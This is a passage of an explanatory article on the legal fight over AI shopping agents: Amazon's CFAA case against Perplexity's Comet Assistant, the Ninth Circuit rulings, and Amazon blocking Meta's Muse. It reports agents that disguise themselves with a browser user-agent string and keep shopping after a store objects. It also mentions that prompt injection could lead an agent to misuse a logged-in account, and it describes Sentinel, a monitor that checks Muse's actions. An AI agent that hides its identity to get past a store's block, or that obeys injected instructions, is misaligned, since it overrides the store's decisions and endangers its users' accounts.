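Kerr (2026), whose work the Ninth Circuit has quoted in an earlier CFAA case, favours an agency test in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy. Under this test, someone given the password to another person's account has permission to use it only while acting as that person's agent. Kerr gives the example of an assistant who logged in to a Gmail account to collect students' assignments for him. He contrasts this with an employee who had a key to his boss's home to feed the pets and trespassed when he used it for another reason. The test would let the Assistant use a customer's login to buy batteries,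 but would not let Perplexity use it for a price survey.

The test works even if Perplexity is the one who enters, but in California it is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where Facebook's refusal prevailed even though the users had agreed. Kerr also asks whether a shopping account is a closed space at all, since many websites use accounts mainly to track customers or calculate shipping. McSherry and colleagues, in a brief that Mozilla joined, similarly argued that a public page does not become private because the reader is logged in. They relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that access "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages. That argument fits the search for batteries better than the checkout, where the customer's address and payment details appear.

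Wu would turn the agency idea into a presumption that an AI company has the user's permission when its agent follows the user's directions. The platform could rebut this by showing that the company used the session for its own purposes. Perplexity would qualify, since Chesney herself found that it received the data to carry out users' requests. Disguising the agent would not count against it either, because Amazon's block targeted the customer's choice of software while the customer's password remained valid.

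This deals with the third design better than the appeals court did, but it puts a heavy burden on Amazon, which cannot see what the customer typed or what Perplexity later does with the captures. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and learn the rest through discovery. But discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, begins only after a lawsuit is filed, so Amazon would have to sue before it knew whether it had a case.

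The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a service acting on a user's request "stands in the user's shoes". The two groups were mainly concerned about journalists and researchers, who study platforms with similar tools, including browser extensions that volunteers install. They cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had stalled, changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. The survey is decent evidence that legal threats discourage research, though it does not isolate the effect of the CFAA.

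In support of Amazon, News/Media Alliance argued that users cannot "pass along" their access to a company that the website owner has expressly shut out. A subscriber's agent that reads behind a paywall can send the articles to an AI company's servers. This concern is legitimate, but Wu's exception would cover at least a company that kept the articles for its own use.

A second publishers' group, Digital Content Next, compared the Assistant with Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other companies' websites. According to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*, the group argued that "Buy for Me" identifies itself, so Perplexity could have done the same. This shows disclosure is technically possible. But "Buy for Me" does not use customers' logins, so the comparison does little to settle whether a store may refuse an agent that a customer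 has let into an account. The National Retail Federation and Airlines for America, an airline association, also filed briefs, but Smith did not record which side they took or discuss their arguments.

### "Order paper towels"

In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal before a panel of 11 judges. It argued that the original three judges had reviewed Chesney's order under the wrong standard, and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" when so few courts had considered the subject (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026)).

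Amazon also had a better example than the severed connection, a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a store. According to the petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then directs the Assistant to Amazon, where it presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through secured pages. Amazon argued that this user never chose to visit its store and that Perplexity "made all the decisions".

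The August opinion doesn't cover this example, because it describes a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com. If choosing the store is part of entering it, Perplexity does more of the entering when it makes that choice. But "all the decisions" is still an exaggeration, because the user decided to buy paper towels, had an Amazon login stored in the browser, and left the choice of store to the Assistant, much as an employer might leave it to a human assistant. By Kerr's test, the Assistant would still be on the user's errand, unless Perplexity had picked Amazon for reasons of its own.

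The court refused the rehearing on Thursday 10 September, and the Assistant could continue shopping at Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

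## What can a platform still do to keep agents out?

Under the August ruling, Amazon can still set rules for its account holders. Smith wrote in a footnote that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users. However, Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to those terms.

Amazon could enforce its terms against its own customers. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Restaurant tables are scarce, so a diner who loses one to a bot may well approve of that policy. But an agent that buys batteries on Amazon leaves plenty for other shoppers, and Amazon would lose a customer with each account it closed. Suing customers would make even less sense, since the damages from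 one order would be tiny.

### Using the contract against Perplexity

Amazon filed its amended complaint on 21 September 2026. Constantin describes it as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The difficulty is that a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

Amazon would avoid that difficulty if it could hold Perplexity to a promise. Amazon says that after "Buy with Pro", Perplexity agreed to keep agents out until the two companies settled terms. If that agreement was a binding contract, it would no longer matter whose computer accesses Amazon's. But Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity made a definite promise and got something in return, such as Amazon dropping its complaint about "Buy with Pro". A vague assurance on a business call would probably not be enough.

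Without such a promise, Amazon could turn to the tort claims that Smith left open. California law allows a company to sue an outsider who knows about its contract with someone else and deliberately causes that person to break it. This claim fits Amazon's facts fairly well. Perplexity has known about Amazon's terms, which require agents to identify themselves, since at least the letter. A customer who uses the Assistant cannot make it identify itself, because Perplexity writes the user-agent string. Perplexity's decision about the string would therefore put the customer in breach.

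Amazon would also have to show that the breach harmed it, and Smith found its evidence of lost goodwill weak. A win on this theory would bring back Rescorla's worry about ad blockers, because a website could sue their makers for interference in the same way.

Trespass is a less promising claim. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California used it to stop a company whose software searched eBay's auctions about 100,000 times a day. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case about a former employee's mass emails, California's Supreme Court required proof that the defendant had damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. The court did not count the effort of blocking the emails as such harm. A customer's agent buying batteries puts little more load on Amazon's servers than the customer would. Amazon's best-documented loss is the time its engineers spent on blocking.

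The amended complaint also disputes the facts behind the August ruling. It alleges that Perplexity's servers connected to Amazon's store while the Assistant was shopping, contrary to what Perplexity told the appeals court. If Amazon can prove this, the ruling loses its main factual support. Smith expressly left open what would follow from "a different record or new facts".

Evidence of a connection would not be enough, because Perplexity also runs a search engine, and a request from its crawlers for a public product page would not show how the Assistant behaves inside a customer's account. Amazon needs to link the connections to logged-in shopping sessions. The case is back with Chesney, who thought Amazon's evidence was strong the first time.

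### Requests and barriers

Amazon can block an agent without first winning a lawsuit. The mildest method is robots.txt, a public text file in which a website's owner names bots and asks them to stay away from some or all of the site's pages. In 2025 Amazon added bots from several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, to its file.

A robots.txt file can't block a bot, which obeys the file only if its maker programmed it to. The file works poorly against shopping agents, since an agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string matches no name on the list. The agent's maker can also argue that the file is meant for crawlers, not for software acting on a customer's instructions.

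Amazon went further with Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can fill in forms, send email and shop. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely and blocked the agent after Meta declined. The blocking began on the evening of Sunday 20 September. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and added that customers had agreed to those conditions.

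The wording helps Amazon in any later lawsuit, because a customer who keeps trying can no longer claim not to know the terms, and Meta can hardly deny knowing them.

According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and of showing people products without regard to their shopping history. A month earlier, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, Amazon had called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". Its charges against Muse are similar, which makes it doubtful that Perplexity's tool is unique.

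The charge about credentials is more serious for Muse than it was for Comet. Perplexity says that Comet users' passwords stay on their own devices, whereas Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that any credentials a person shares, including passwords typed into Muse's browser, go into secure storage on a computer in Meta's cloud. The announcement says that Muse can use these credentials but "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

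Amazon says that Meta's system stores credentials, and it does. Meta's answer, that it keeps passwords from the AI model, addresses a slightly different accusation. This is a sensible precaution, because an attacker using prompt injection cannot make the model reveal a password it never received, but the attacker might still get the model to misuse an account that is already logged in. Meta plans a version for later in 2026 that it will be unable to look inside, which implies that it can look inside the current one.

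### Does the August ruling protect Muse?

Smith's reasoning probably doesn't protect Muse, or at least not nearly as well as it protects Comet. Muse runs on what Meta calls a virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. Each user has their own, with its own browser, and Axios confirms that it runs on Meta's infrastructure. When a user asks Muse for batteries, the request reaches Amazon from a machine in Meta's cloud. Meta therefore communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and Smith relied on the fact that Perplexity does not.

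Meta's best reply would be that the virtual machine effectively belongs to the user. If someone rents a computer in a data centre and browses Amazon from it, few people would say that the data centre's owner had accessed Amazon. Meta designed the machine so that no other user's agent can reach it, and users can watch the browser work.

Muse does more than a rented computer, though. Meta says that a second agent, Sentinel, runs beside Muse and must approve anything it sends to the internet. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks outgoing activity against authorisation policies. Meta can argue that this enforces the user's wishes, since people choose what Muse may do and Muse asks before it makes a purchase. Amazon could argue that Sentinel is a checkpoint, built and run by Meta, that Muse must pass to reach Amazon's servers. Smith left room for liability where a company's control over an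 agent gains it entry, and Sentinel would be obvious evidence of that control.

Muse also keeps working after its user closes the app, and it makes unprompted suggestions. A user who told Muse to buy a 12-pack at Amazon has plainly chosen to go there, but this is less clear for a user who mentioned a dinner party last week and receives a proposed shopping list.

The same design probably makes Muse easier to block. Requests from a cloud service usually come from internet address ranges that a store can learn to recognise, while Comet's come from millions of home connections and are mixed with those of ordinary shoppers. Meta could disguise Muse's requests by sending them through home connections, but doing so after a store had explicitly refused access would make Meta look much more like an intruder.

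TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon's statement on Muse, as Constantin quotes it, says that "agentic third-party applications such as Muse" must respect a store's decision about whether to take part. That rule would cover Google's and OpenAI's agents, which makes the report plausible, but the statement names neither company and doesn't confirm a plan to block them.

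### Amazon's agents in other people's shops

Amazon has its own shopping agents. In 2024 it introduced Rufus, a chatbot that answers questions about products, and it later combined Rufus with its voice assistant Alexa as Alexa for Shopping. These agents work inside Amazon's store with Amazon's data, so permission is not an issue.

"Buy for Me", which Amazon began testing in April 2025, does raise it. When Amazon does not sell a product, the customer can use "Buy for Me" to order it from the brand's website. The customer confirms the order in Amazon's app, and Amazon's software fills in the customer's name, address and payment details at the brand's checkout.

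In January 2026 several small retailers complained publicly that Amazon had listed their goods without asking, and some had received orders for things they no longer sold. Amazon replied that any business could ask to be removed.

This was clearly useful to Perplexity. That same month Amazon told Chesney that its shopping bot differed from Perplexity's and that the comparison was a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). "Buy for Me" does differ in that it identifies itself, works without customers' logins, and stops when the shop objects. Perplexity and Meta both carried on after Amazon objected.

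But Amazon also complains that Meta never told it Muse was coming, and the owners of those small shops could say the same of Amazon. Amazon would have broken a rule that an agent's maker must ask first, but not one that it must leave when told to. Having to tell agents to leave is much easier for a company with a legal department and engineers who can spot an unannounced agent than for a shop that learns about "Buy for Me" when a strange order arrives.

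### Letting agents in on terms

Other retailers have preferred to negotiate. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, and in October Walmart announced a similar arrangement. The store remained the seller, and OpenAI charged merchants a fee on completed purchases. A retailer that agrees to this knows that an agent is involved and can decide which products to offer and how orders are handed over, but it accepts that the customer may never visit its website.

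That is a smaller sacrifice for Etsy or Walmart than for Amazon. Both were trying to win shoppers who might otherwise have started at Amazon, whereas Amazon already had those shoppers and charged advertisers to reach them.

On 3 November 2025, the day before Amazon sued Perplexity, Amazon and OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract for OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud computers. The contract did not open Amazon's store to OpenAI's agents. Meta is also a business partner of Amazon, Constantin notes, but Amazon still blocked Muse. Jassy's stated hope of working with outside agents may be sincere, but large contracts for other business have evidently not been enough for an agent to gain access to the store.

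Agent makers are meanwhile reducing their need for such agreements. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. Shops can process this like any other card number, so Muse can pay at stores that have never dealt with Meta. These stores can still refuse the agent if they recognise it.

### Who ends up choosing the shop?

If stores may exclude any agent they dislike, Amazon gains the most, because it is the store shoppers would miss most. A customer who wanted one assistant to compare batteries everywhere would have to leave out the country's largest online store or use Amazon's own assistant there. Amazon could also admit outside agents only if they show sponsored listings or pay a commission.

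When the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon for monopolisation in 2023, it accused the company of replacing relevant search results with paid adverts, which an independent agent could spare shoppers. But the commission has to prove its accusation, and American antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. Perplexity's complaint that Amazon wants to stifle competition would therefore not necessarily make Amazon admit an agent.

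If agents may go wherever their users send them, power shifts to the companies that make them, such as Meta. A person who asks for paper towels without naming a store lets the agent choose one, and stores would pay a lot to be chosen. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in revenue. Meta promises not to share Muse's conversations with its ad systems, but that promise would not prevent it from charging stores a commission on what Muse buys.

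This power could reach further than Amazon's, since Amazon controls one store and a popular agent would influence sales at many. So far it is mostly a prospect. According to Jassy, outside agents brought Amazon very few visitors in 2025. Adobe, which measures visits to American retail websites, found that traffic from AI services grew by 693% over the 2025 holiday season compared with a year earlier, but from a low base. Adobe was also mainly counting people who clicked a link in a chatbot, rather than agents that did the buying.

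Amazon's power over shoppers is therefore the more pressing worry today. Meta could change that faster than a startup like Perplexity could, because Muse is free for most uses and available in an app people already have on their phones. Switching to a rival agent is easy in the first week but becomes less attractive once Muse has learned a household's budget and dietary restrictions.
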